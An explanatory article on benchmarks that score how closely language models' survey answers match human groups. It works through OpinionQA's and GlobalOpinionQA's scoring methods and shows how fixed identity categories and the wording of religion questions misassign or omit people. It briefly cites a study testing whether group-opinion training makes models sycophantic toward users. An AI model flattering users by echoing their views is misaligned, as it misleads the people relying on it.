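# Fixed identity categories in opinion-alignment benchmarks and the people they misrepresent

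## How a benchmark compares a model's answers with a group's

An opinion-alignment benchmark scores a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, by how closely its answers to survey questions match those of a human group, such as Muslims, women, Democrats or Russians. Researchers take these groups from the same surveys, where people also report their religion, sex, party or country by choosing from a fixed list. Some people reject the list, and others choose the same answer for very different reasons. A score for "Muslims" therefore depends on who was counted under that label as well as on the model.

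Such scores are useful to developers because chatbots often express a view when people ask them questions that have no correct answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that replied that the death penalty should not exist, and Anthropic models that replied that AI is not an existential threat. Such replies are hard to predict because so many people influence them. Internet users wrote the text that the model learned from, paid workers gave feedback on its outputs, and the company's staff made the design choices. The scores are also useful to social scientists and market researchers who would like to use models in place of survey respondents, which only works if the models' answers resemble those of the people they replace.

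### What a survey supplies

A closed question has a fixed list of answers, and in a forced-choice format the survey respondent must pick exactly one. An open question lets people reply in their own words. Pollsters prefer closed questions because they can count the answers. The list need not be arbitrary. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, often tries a question in open form first and bases the answer options on what people wrote.

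Counting a group's answers to a question gives its opinion distribution, the share of the group that chose each option. If a pollster asks how much people worry about crime, for example, the distribution might be 40% "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". These shares show the disagreement within the group, which a summary such as "most of them worry" leaves out.

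The people who answer a survey never match the population exactly, so pollsters give each respondent a survey weight, which sets how much that person's answer counts. If 60 women and 40 men respond from a population that is half women and half men, each woman gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each man gets 50/40, or 1.25. If 30 of the women and 10 of the men say yes, the raw share of yes answers is 40% and the weighted share is 37.5%. Real weights correct for several traits at once and for people who did not reply, but the arithmetic is the same. Weights can only correct an imbalance among people who took part and whose traits the pollster recorded.

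### OpinionQA, from questionnaire to distribution

Santurkar and colleagues built their benchmark, OpinionQA, from 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021. The topics include guns, driverless vehicles, race, privacy and family life. The surveys went to the American Trends Panel, a standing pool of about 10,000 people. Pew recruits them by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, pays them to take part, and reaches households without internet by phone or by giving them a tablet. Between 2,500 and 10,300 people answered each survey.

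The team took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from these surveys and changed them as little as possible. They rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones so that each could stand alone, and left out questions whose wording depends on the respondent's previous answer.

OpinionQA then sorts respondents into groups by their answers to twelve identity questions, which cover region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, attendance at religious services, party, income and political ideology. Each answer option is a group label, and OpinionQA has 60 of them. (The paper's appendix lists 61 options, but the results tables have no row for people who live with a partner.) A respondent gets one label per question, so a Catholic widow in Ohio has her answer about gun laws counted in the distributions for Catholics, widowed people and Midwesterners. OpinionQA has no separate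 distribution for Catholic widows.

For any group, the human opinion distribution on a question is the weighted sum of its members' answers. In the paper's notation,

D(q) = Σ w(h) · F(h, q)

where h runs over the people in the group, F(h, q) marks the option that person h chose on question q, and the weights w(h) add up to 1.

The researchers need a different procedure for the model because it is a single respondent rather than a group. They give it the question as text, with a letter in front of each option. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so they can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer should come. Suppose these are 0.42, 0.12, 0.06 and practically zero, with 0.03 on "E" for "Refused" and the rest on tokens that are not answers. The researchers set aside the refusal and the irrelevant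 tokens and divide each of the four remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.60. The result, 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, is the model's opinion distribution. They compute the refusal rate separately, here 0.03 out of 0.63, or about 5%.

That step involves some judgement. On average, the nine models in the study put at least 30% of their probability on the answer letters, which the team took as enough to show that the numbers are not noise. OpenAI disclosed only the 100 most probable tokens and AI21 Labs only the top 10, so the team filled in an upper bound for the probability of any missing letter. It is also debatable whether a spread of probability over four letters is an "opinion". Santurkar and colleagues use the word for brevity and deny that models hold opinions of their own. They also leave open whether a match on multiple-choice questions carries over to ordinary conversation.

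### The alignment score, worked by hand

With two distributions over the same options, what remains is to measure how far apart they are. Survey answers usually have an order, and OpinionQA uses a distance that respects it. The 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving the whole of the probability by one option costs 1. The alignment score over a set of questions Q is

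A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ ( 1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1) )

Here |Q| is the number of questions, and N is the number of answer options for a given question, excluding refusal. The largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when all of the group's answers are at one end of the scale and all of the model's are at the other. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the score between 0 (as far apart as possible) and 1 (identical).

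Take the question about crime and the two distributions already given:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The model has 30 percentage points too many on the first option and 10 too few on each of the other three. Moving 10 points by one step, 10 by two steps and 10 by three steps gives a distance of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60. Dividing by N − 1 = 3 gives 0.20, so the score for this question is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The benchmark averages the scores for all questions.

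The score depends on the order of the options. If a whole group answered "a great deal", a model that put everything on "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and a model that put everything on "not at all" would score 0. A measure that ignored order would treat the two as equally wrong, which is the reason Santurkar and colleagues give for their choice. They give a closing option that doesn't fit the order, such as "neither good nor bad", the average position of the others, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither" become 1, 2 and 1.5.

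An alignment score of 0.80, like that of the model in the table, can be worse than an uninformed guess. A model that gave each of the four options 25% would score 0.83 against this group. An even spread never scores below 0.5 on an ordered question, whatever the group thinks. A model that put everything on "a great deal", the group's most common answer, would score only 0.67. The score therefore favors spread-out answers over concentrated ones, and most of the difference between a good model and an uninformed guess falls in the upper part of the scale. Small differences can also matter, since 0.01 on a four-option question corresponds to 3 people in 100 moving by one option.

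### GlobalOpinionQA, where the group is the country

OpinionQA is limited to the United States and to English. A few months later, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied a similar procedure across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that compares beliefs and values across the world. For each question and country, they calculate each option's share by dividing the number of respondents who chose it by the number who answered. The published formula doesn't include survey weights.

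The benchmark groups people only by country. An Orthodox Christian in Moscow and a Muslim in Kazan both count toward Russia's average, so their views can't be distinguished in the scores. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that averaging "elides the fact that there is significant variability in opinions within a country", but defend it as a simplification that any such comparison needs. Later in the paper they add that it is unclear what to do when people in one country disagree. This seriously limits the benchmark's use for studying religious groups, since it can show that a model is far from Turkey's average answer but not which people in Turkey the model misrepresents.

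GlobalOpinionQA also uses a different distance. It scores similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. The first step is to average the two distributions into a midpoint, which for the table above is 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. Each distribution's divergence from the midpoint is the sum, over all options, of its share times the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the midpoint's share. This gives 0.078 for the group and 0.121 for the model. The mean of the two is 0.099, and its square root, 0.315, is the Jensen-Shannon distance, so the similarity is 0.68.

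The same pair of distributions scores 0.80 by OpinionQA's rule and 0.68 by GlobalOpinionQA's. Natural logarithms would have given 0.74. All three figures are correct, but a reader learns nothing about the models by comparing a score from one benchmark with a score from the other. Protocols also vary among studies that use GlobalOpinionQA. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses 969 of the questions and 15 countries, and warns that its values are not comparable with other evaluations on the same data. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed set of 2,088 questions with 28,763 country-question pairs.

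The Wasserstein distance suits answers that fall on a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". It is much less suited to a list of five national problems, because the options have no order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore uses it only for ordered answers. For unordered ones, the paper uses the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances on OpinionQA, along with their average. Reporting both distances seems safer when a conclusion might depend on which one is used.

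### Default, steered and nearest-respondent scoring

Researchers can ask a model the same survey question in more than one way. To get a default score, they ask it without indicating who should be answering, then compare the model's answers with each group's. This score comes closest to showing whose opinions the model reflects.

Steering means telling the model to answer as a member of a named group. Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. One places an identity question and its answer, in Pew's wording, before the survey question. Another supplies a short biographical reply in free text, and the third instructs the model to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. They steered towards 22 of the groups, including Protestants, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and atheists, on 500 questions where the groups often disagree. The steered score for each question is based on whichever prompt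 came closest to the group's real answers. This makes the score generous, because nobody could choose the best prompt without the survey results. GlobalOpinionQA steers the model with a line that asks how someone from a given country would respond. Durmus and colleagues also tested a milder cue, translating the question into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country.

The nearest-respondent method compares the model with individual respondents instead of group distributions. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, used it on Pew surveys about religion in India and other parts of Asia, dropping any question that some respondents had not been asked. For each question, they took the model's most frequent answer over several paraphrases and random seeds and compared it with each respondent's answer. The Hamming distance is the fraction of questions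 on which the two differ. If the model's answers are B, A, C, A and a respondent's are B, A, D, A, the distance is 1/4. The team then took the closest respondents, 1,000 in India and 100 in each of the other places, and reported the most common age band, religion, sex and so on among them as the model's "profile".

Shankar and colleagues argue that scoring each identity question separately ignores how traits occur together, while measuring a single distance to whole respondents does not. The argument has some merit, but the last step loses part of this benefit. It builds the profile from the most common trait on each question separately, so the profile need not describe any actual respondent. It also favours groups that are numerous in the sample. For India, the profile for most of the tested models was a married Hindu man aged 35 to 44 in the rural north, but about four-fifths of the country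 is Hindu, so the religion in that profile was almost inevitable. Shankar and colleagues attribute the female profile for Vietnam to the larger number of women in the survey. The South Korean result is more informative, because the nearest respondents were mostly Buddhist although the largest part of the public reported no religion. The method also keeps only the model's top answer and discards the rest of its distribution.

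### Score levels from 2023 to 2026

The first OpinionQA results are still worth knowing because later papers cite them so often, although none of the nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models tested is current. All 60 groups were closer to the general American public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Training on human feedback, which is meant to make models more agreeable to people, lowered the scores of OpenAI's models. Text-davinci-003, which had this training, scored between 0.66 and 0.72 depending on the group, while the small and much cruder ada scored between 0.78 and 0.84. A good part of this difference is probably due to how the score is calculated. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which results in a low score against any group whose members are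 divided. The differences between groups were small compared with the difference between the two models. For text-davinci-003, scores for religious groups ranged from 0.692 for Orthodox Christians to 0.716 for agnostics.

More recent figures come from Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, who tested 15 models with OpinionQA's metric. Instead of reading token probabilities, they obtained a distribution in three ways that work on any commercial model. They asked the same question five times and counted the answers, or asked five paraphrases of it, or asked the model outright to state the percentages. They also tried calibration, a simple regression that learns from real survey results how to correct a model's numbers. These are their OpinionQA scores for the strongest model of each family, without any identity in the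 prompt:

| Model | Five repeats | Five paraphrases | Stated percentages | Stated percentages, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.725 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.753 | 0.793 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| Mistral Large | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.654 | 0.799 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.884 | 0.879 |

How a model is asked affects the score more than which model is used. Claude scores almost 0.2 higher when it states percentages than when it answers five times. Small differences in the table are not very reliable because the study kept only a tenth of its 38 OpinionQA questions for testing, or about four, each compared with many groups.

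Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that the two ways of asking, emulation and estimation, are different tasks. In emulation, a model repeatedly answers as one person, and the answers together form the distribution. In estimation, it predicts the distribution directly. They used 59 four-option economic questions from one of OpinionQA's 15 surveys and averaged the results over the whole public and six groups. Their Wasserstein distances are in option steps, so dividing by three and subtracting the result from one gives a score on OpinionQA's scale. Claude Opus 4.6, using estimation, had a distance of 0.267, a score of 0.91. An even spread over the four options had a distance of 0.582, a score of 0.81. Emulation gave a different ranking. Three open models that had only their initial training on text scored about 0.85 to 0.86, while the versions tuned to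 be assistants scored 0.77 to 0.81, no better than the even spread.

A score of 0.91 for a stated distribution is therefore evidence that the model has a fair idea of how Americans answered Pew's questions. It is weak evidence of what the model will tell a user who asks for a view. Much of the recent rise in scores comes from stated distributions.

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) applied OpinionQA's formula to Pew's Asian surveys. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.95 on non-religious questions and about 0.90 on questions whose text mentions religion. A high GlobalOpinionQA score can also hide a lack of fit with individual countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same with each of its six best-matched countries, even though these countries differ somewhat from one another.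 The paper interprets this as an average view across countries rather than sensitivity to any one of them.

The newest models do better still, but on an easier task. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a question and asked for the distribution in one population group, such as an age band. On opinion surveys, their predictions had a total variation distance of about 0.06, meaning that roughly 6 answers in 100 would have to change to match the group's actual distribution. The distance was 0.068 for a simple statistical model that adjusts the national result by the group's usual difference from it. Neither figure can be compared with an OpinionQA score, because the national result was given in advance. Imam sells a competing system, which his paper reports performs about as well as Claude on these surveys.

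### SimBench, SocioBench and the warning against optimising

Two benchmarks from 2025 changed what counts as a good score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA among them, and dealt with the problem of the even spread by building it into the scale. Their score is

S = 100 · ( 1 − TVD(human, model) / TVD(human, even spread) )

where TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect match gets 100, and a model no better than an even spread gets 0. For the table on crime the two distances are 0.30 and 0.20, and the score is −50. (In practice the lower distance is an average over a whole dataset, which keeps the fraction from exploding when a group really is evenly divided.) The model that earned a respectable-looking 0.80 from OpinionQA turns out to be worse than ignorance. Of 45 real models the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.80,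 and ten fell below zero.

SocioBench, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), compares a model's answers with those of individual people. It uses data from the International Social Survey Programme, with 481,629 respondents in more than 30 countries and ten subject areas, including religion. The researchers describe a respondent to the model by age, sex, education, religious affiliation and other traits, ask it a question that the respondent answered, and count exact matches. The models they tested were right 33% to 39% of the time on average, compared with 22% for random guessing. A score of 100% is unrealistic because two people with the same description can disagree. Wang and colleagues do not estimate the highest achievable score, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

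All these projects treat a closer match as progress, but Santurkar and colleagues were more reserved about OpinionQA. They described it as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", because a model that matched a group perfectly would also match its prejudices. They added that no model can agree by default with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that one that adapts to each user's political views might deepen the divide between the two groups.

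Later researchers have nonetheless begun to fit their methods to the survey answers. Kambhatla and colleagues train their calibration on 80% of the questions in each dataset, and *Demographic Pluralism* sets aside 35% of the GlobalOpinionQA questions for methods that need training data. A badly drawn group makes a benchmark's score misleading, but once developers train on that group's distribution, the model also learns to reproduce it, including any errors in how the identity question sorted people.

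## Who is lost between the questionnaire and the score

A person can get lost in four ways. If nothing on the list fits, they may pick the nearest option, and their opinions then count toward a group they don't belong to. They may choose an option like "Other", which groups them with people they have little in common with. They may refuse to answer, in which case researchers usually leave them out of the groups. Or they may find an option that fits, but benchmark designers later merge it with another or drop it.

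Researchers can count refusals, residual answers and dropped categories from the traces they leave in the data, but not the people who settled for the nearest option, because their answers look the same as those of people the option fits.

### When no option fits

OpinionQA's religion question is "What is your present religion, if any?" Santurkar and colleagues list twelve options: Protestant, Roman Catholic, Mormon, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, atheist, agnostic, "Other" and "Nothing in particular". Someone who identifies simply as Christian will not find "Christian" on the list. A Jew who doesn't believe in God could truthfully choose "Jewish" or "Atheist", and that choice determines which group's distribution includes their views on guns and driverless cars.

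The other lists are shorter. Race has five options (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and "Other"), so a Black Dominican gets only one label even though both "Black" and "Hispanic" are accurate. The options for party are Republican, Democrat, Independent and "Something else", and the only options for sex are Male and Female.

The sex question asks which sex the respondent was assigned at birth, and a transgender man or a non-binary person may well be able to answer that accurately. The error comes when researchers read the answer as gender. Santurkar and colleagues use the heading "Gender" for the same two groups in their steering test. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, where they trained models on the opinions of particular groups to test whether this also changed how readily the models agree with users. They took their "gender" groups from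 the sex column, so a transgender man who answered "Female" counts as a woman in their data. Transgender and non-binary people are a small share of adults, so this hardly changes the averages for men and women, but it means that neither study has a score for transgender or non-binary people.

A questionnaire can avoid some of these problems. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,832 people in the United States to discuss controversial topics in groups of four, then tested whether model-run characters with the same profiles changed their minds in the same way. Participants could choose more than one race, and they could write in their own answers for gender, race and party, but not for religion.

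### What ends up under "Other"

Residual categories at least avoid giving people a false label. OpinionQA has four: "Other" and "Nothing in particular" for religion, "Other" for race, and "Something else" for party. A Sikh and a Wiccan both belong under "Other" for religion. A Native American and a person with one Black and one White parent may both fall under "Other" for race.

The scores for these groups are hard to use. Of the five racial groups, "Other" has the lowest score with all nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested. With text-davinci-003 it scored 0.680, while the other four scored between 0.698 and 0.707. Among the party groups, by contrast, people who chose "Something else" have the highest score with eight of the nine models. If a model scored badly for Hindus, a developer would know whose opinions to look into. The low score for "Other" might be due to Native Americans,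 to people of several races, or to the small number of respondents, and a developer can't tell which from the published scores.

No residual category appears in OpinionQA's steering test. Its 22 groups are:

- Northeast and South
- people with a college degree and people who did not finish high school
- men and women
- liberals, moderates and conservatives
- people with family incomes above $100,000 and below $30,000
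- Democrats and Republicans
- Black, White, Asian and Hispanic people
- Protestants, Jews, Hindus, atheists and Muslims

Part of the reason may be practical, since "pretend you are an Other" is not a clear instruction in the way "pretend you are a Democrat" is. But this can't explain why seven of the twelve religion options are missing, since they include Catholics and "nothing in particular", which are easy to put into a prompt. Independents are also missing, as is every group defined by age, citizenship, marital status or attendance at services. The finding that steering usually brings a model somewhat closer to a group is therefore based on groups that have familiar names and that people have written a lot about.

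Some later work does try to predict the opinions of people who chose "Nothing in particular". In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write character sketches from people's survey answers, film reviews or shopping records, and tested whether the sketches helped to predict how groups, including this one, answer surveys. This is better than leaving these people out, though it assumes that they have enough in common to be worth predicting together.

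Residual labels cause a different problem when researchers use them to describe an individual. The religion question in DEBATE has no option for Hindus or Buddhists, so both fall under "Other Non-Christian Religion". Chuang and colleagues insert each participant's answers into a fixed text to create the instructions for that participant's character. The instructions for a Hindu's character give its religious affiliation as "Other Non-Christian Religion" and state what it thinks of the Bible and whether it is an evangelical Christian, so the model has little basis for inferring a Hindu outlook.

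### People who decline to answer

Pew's respondents may decline any question, including those about identity. They decline OpinionQA's opinion questions about 1.5% of the time, and Santurkar and colleagues leave these refusals out of the opinion distributions. Respondents who refuse to state their religion still count toward the general public, and toward men or women, but toward none of the twelve religious groups, because OpinionQA has no group for them.

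Zhao and colleagues handle refusals similarly, dropping a respondent from any identity question for which the answer is missing, refused or outside their categories, but keeping the person for the others. Someone can therefore contribute to the Democratic group without contributing to any marital group. The Pew party variable they use puts people who lean to neither party in the same category as people who don't know or refuse to answer. The study drops all of them, although having no party is a fairly common political position.

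Leaving refusals out can do harm because the people who refuse probably hold different opinions from those who answer. A person who won't tell a pollster their religion, for example, may also be more private or more distrustful than average. Researchers could check this quite easily by comparing the two groups' opinion distributions, since people who skip the religion question usually answer the rest of the survey.

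In DEBATE, 192 of the 2,832 recruits, or 6.8%, gave no demographic information. The questionnaire has a "Prefer not to answer" option for most questions, including religion.

A Pew respondent who dislikes the list of religions can choose "Other" or "Nothing in particular", or decline to answer, so "forced choice" is a matter of degree. Much of the forcing happens afterwards, when researchers build a benchmark that leaves out those answers.

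### Categories that later studies merge or drop

People who live with a partner have no row in OpinionQA's results, and later researchers who used the same Pew answers classified them differently. Zhao and colleagues combine them with married people. Lee and colleagues give them their own group but have none for people who are separated.

The table below shows how many groups each study has for some of the identity questions.

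| | OpinionQA, default scores | OpinionQA, steering | Zhao and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 12 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Race | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sex or gender | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Party | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Marital status | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Age | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All identity questions | 60 | 22 | 13 | 50 |

Zhao and colleagues discard the most demographic detail, keeping only party, gender, education, income and marital status. They count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, so a reluctant Republican-leaning independent and a lifelong Republican have the same label. They reduce six levels of education to three and five income bands to three, and they group divorced, separated and widowed people as "previously married".

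The five religion options in Lee and colleagues' study are Protestant, Roman Catholic, atheist, agnostic and "Nothing in particular". There is no option for Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Mormons or Orthodox Christians, and no "Other". In the basic version of the method, a model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) reads a person's survey answers or shopping history and infers their religion, race and other traits, choosing from these fixed lists. No religion option is correct for a Muslim. If the model picks one anyway, the person is again reduced to the nearest option, but this time has no say in the choice.

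Some of the missing groups are among those that most need checking. Santurkar and colleagues identified three groups that all nine models they tested represented poorly: people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people. Zhao and colleagues include no age or religious groups, and they combine widowed people with divorced and separated people. Lee and colleagues don't include Mormons. A developer who uses either set of groups can't tell whether newer models have improved for all three.

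Merging groups matters more when their opinions differ more. DEBATE has one option, "No Religion/Atheist/Agnostic", for people whom OpinionQA divides among atheists, agnostics and "Nothing in particular". OpinionQA's results set a minimum for the difference between atheists and "Nothing in particular". The model ada scored 0.784 for atheists and 0.824 for "Nothing in particular". Two towns that are 10 and 14 miles from your home must be at least 4 miles apart, and the same rule holds for the distance behind OpinionQA's scores, so the two groups' opinions differ by at least 0.04 on the same scale. On a question with four options, that is equivalent to 12 people in 100 moving their answers by one option.

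Sampling error may account for part of this difference, but the real difference could also be much larger, because the calculation only gives a minimum. Still, 0.04 is almost as large as the widest gap between any two religious groups with that model. Merging atheists with people who are "nothing in particular" combines groups that answer Pew's questions quite differently.

For divorced and widowed people, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.01. This gives less reason to object to merging them, though it doesn't prove that they think alike.

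### Why researchers cut categories

The usual reason for leaving out small groups is that their estimates are unreliable. If half of a group holds an opinion, the share who report it in a random sample of 300 members will be within about 6 percentage points of half 95% of the time. With 50 members the margin is about 14 points, and with 30 it is about 18. Survey weights generally widen these margins.

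Zhao and colleagues say they chose groups with enough respondents for a stable most common answer. They use a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members answered it. They also need the groups to be comparable, because they test whether the same amount of training helps some groups more than others. To do this, they train on the same questions and the same number of examples for each group in a category, which is harder when a group has too few answers to many questions.

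Hu and colleagues set a much higher minimum in SimBench, where a group from OpinionQA needs at least 300 respondents. The OpinionQA questions in SimBench average 5,339 responses, so a group must typically make up about 5.6% of the sample to qualify. Muslims are about 1% of American adults, so a typical question would have about 53 Muslim respondents. Hu and colleagues also cite small group size as their reason for not testing combinations such as women aged 30 to 49, since each added trait makes the group smaller.

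There are good statistical reasons to set a minimum group size, but doing so excludes people in a predictable pattern. It has little effect on men, women or Democrats, but it removes most minority religions and some of the harder tests. Hu and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy when predicting groups defined by religious practice, politics or religious affiliation than groups defined by age or gender.

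OpinionQA, by contrast, publishes scores for Hindus and Orthodox Christians, who can number only a few dozen in a survey of 2,500 people. Those scores are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Publishing them with a margin of error would be better than leaving the groups out, because readers can allow for the uncertainty but probably won't notice that a group is missing.

Leaving groups out can also make a study's conclusions seem broader than they are. Lee and colleagues report that character sketches based on people's earlier answers to the same survey are especially helpful for predicting the answers of small groups. Their lists of groups don't include Muslims or Jews, so this finding is not evidence about either.

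At a minimum, researchers could state whom they removed. Zhao and colleagues do this well. They describe each merger and exclusion in an appendix, and write that a reader "sees 13 groups and not the respondents who fit none of them".

### A new category in the US race and ethnicity standard

The category lists can change. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for US federal statistics, revised its 1997 standard for race and ethnicity. Under the old standard, agencies normally asked about Hispanic origin in a separate question, and they counted people with Middle Eastern or North African origins as White. The new standard has a single question with seven categories, including "Middle Eastern or North African", and people can choose as many as apply.

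The change is reaching federal forms slowly. OMB first gave agencies until March 2029 to comply, and in September 2025 it extended the deadline by six months. In December 2025 Mark Calabria, the chief statistician of the United States, said the Trump administration had begun reviewing the standard and had not decided the outcome. The 2024 version was still in force then.

The standard applies to federal agencies, not to Pew or benchmark developers. Private pollsters still have a reason to follow it, because they use census figures to weight their samples. But it can't help with the surveys in OpinionQA, which date from 2017 to 2021. An Egyptian American who took part is probably recorded as "White" or "Other", and researchers can't reclassify them from the race answer alone.

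Future surveys could include the new Middle Eastern or North African category, but the group might still be too small to score. About 3.5 million people, or 1% of the population, reported a Middle Eastern or North African origin in the 2020 census. A sample of 5,339 would include about 53 of them, which meets Zhao and colleagues' minimum but is far below SimBench's.

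## How the wording of a religion question changes who counts as religious

The size of a religious group depends partly on how pollsters ask about religion. Field (2014), in *Measuring religious affiliation in Great Britain*, compared surveys from around 2011 and found that between a quarter and a half of the population had no religion, depending on the question. Most of the people whose label changes have a weak tie to Christianity. When a benchmark compares a model with "Christians" or with people of no religion, the pollster's choice of wording has already determined which group most of these people are counted in.

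### Two questions in Britain

The census of England and Wales asks "What is your religion?" The British Social Attitudes survey (BSA), which the research company NatCen has run almost every year since 1983, asks "Do you regard yourself as belonging to any particular religion?" It then asks only people who say yes which one. In 2001, 16% of British adults had no religion according to the census and 41% according to BSA.

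The two sources differ in more than wording, so a fairer test puts both questions to similar people at the same time. The polling company YouGov did this in February 2021 for Humanists UK, a charity for non-religious people. It put one question to each of two separate online samples of about 1,000 British adults. Humanists UK's *New survey reveals how Census question leads people to tick a religious* (2021) reports that 47% answered "No religion" to the census question and 54% to the BSA question. The 47% covers only England and Wales, while the 54% seems to include Scotland, but Scotland has fewer than a tenth of Britain's adults and probably explains no more than a point of the difference. Chance matters more, because with samples this small the true effect of the wording could be anything from about 2 to 12 points.

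An earlier government test found a larger effect. In June 2008 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census, asked some people for their religion "even if not currently practising" and others whether they regarded themselves as belonging to a religion. In the first group 15% reported no religion, compared with 29% in the second.

Field also compares the 2011 census with surveys from about the same time. His census figures leave out children and people who skipped the question.

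| Question | Source | Christian | Another religion | No religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is your religion even if you are not currently practising?" | ONS, face to face, 2010 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| "What is your religion?" | Census, 2011 | 66% | 8% | 27% |
| "What is your religion?" | ONS, face to face, 2011–12 | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| "Which religion, if any, do you regard yourself as belonging to?" | Opinion Research Business, online, 2010 | 53% | 8% | 39% |
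| "What is your religion?" | YouGov, online, 2011 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| "Do you regard yourself as belonging to any particular religion?" | BSA, face to face, 2010–11 | 45% | 7% | 48% |
| "Do you regard yourself as belonging to any particular religion?" | YouGov, online, 2010 | 41% | 6% | 53% |

The share of people reporting no religion is 20 points higher with the BSA question than with the census question in the face-to-face surveys, and 13 points higher in YouGov's online polls. The survey method also matters. When asked "What is your religion?", 28% of people reported no religion to an interviewer, compared with 40% online. Field suggests YouGov's panel may have had too few older people, who are more often religious.

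Surveys that ask the same question in the same way can still get different results. The British Election Study used BSA's wording in face-to-face interviews in 1983 and found 26% with no religion, while BSA found 33% in 1983–85. That gap is as large as the one in YouGov's 2021 test, so a single pair of surveys is weak evidence of a wording effect. The case for a wording effect depends on how many comparisons point the same way.

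The share of people with a religion other than Christianity stays between 5% and 8% throughout the table. A British benchmark's group of Muslims or Hindus would therefore be about the same size whichever question the pollster used, but the size of its Christian group would depend on the question. If everyone who tells BSA they belong to a Christian denomination would also answer "Christian" to the ONS, then about three in ten of the Christians in the 2011–12 ONS survey would not count as Christians in BSA. A benchmark built on BSA would therefore count their opinions on every other subject under a different group.

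The two British series have since come closer together, so the wording effect measured in 2001 is a poor guide to the effect in 2021. The Christian share of the population in the census fell from 72% in 2001 to 59% in 2011 and 46% in 2021, according to *Christian decline*, an analysis by British Religion in Numbers (BRIN). BSA's estimate was 38% in 2018 and 2019. The difference of 8 points is probably a little too small, because the census figure includes children and people who left the question blank, but among adults in 2001 the difference was 24 points. BRIN explains that the census question used to pick up millions of people for whom being Christian meant very little, and that many of them have since moved to "No religion". BSA had counted fewer of these people as Christian in the first place.

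### Why the answers differ

"What is your religion?" implies that the person has one. Before the 2011 census the ONS accepted that the question was "potentially leading". The polling company Gallup used to ask Britons "What is your religious denomination?", which implies that they also belong to a denomination, and put "no religion" at the end of the list. In 1996, 16% of its respondents said they had no religion, the same share as in the 2001 census.

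BSA's question starts with a yes-or-no filter, so a person can say no before seeing a list of religions. It also asks about belonging, which many people may take to mean membership of a church. Those who say yes then choose from labels such as Church of England, Methodist and Baptist, whereas the census has a single box for all Christians. BRIN argues that specific labels discourage people with no connection to a particular church. Each of these differences tends to make BSA count fewer people as religious than the census does, and none of the comparisons above can separate their effects.

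The position of "no religion" in the list may also have an effect. Until the end of 2010, an ONS household survey asked "What is your religion, even if you are not currently practising?" and listed "no religion" last. In January 2011, the ONS shortened the question to "What is your religion?" and put "no religion" first, to match the census. Within a quarter, about 5% of the population moved from Christian to no religion. The new quarter alone had more than 100,000 interviews, so sampling error does not explain the shift.

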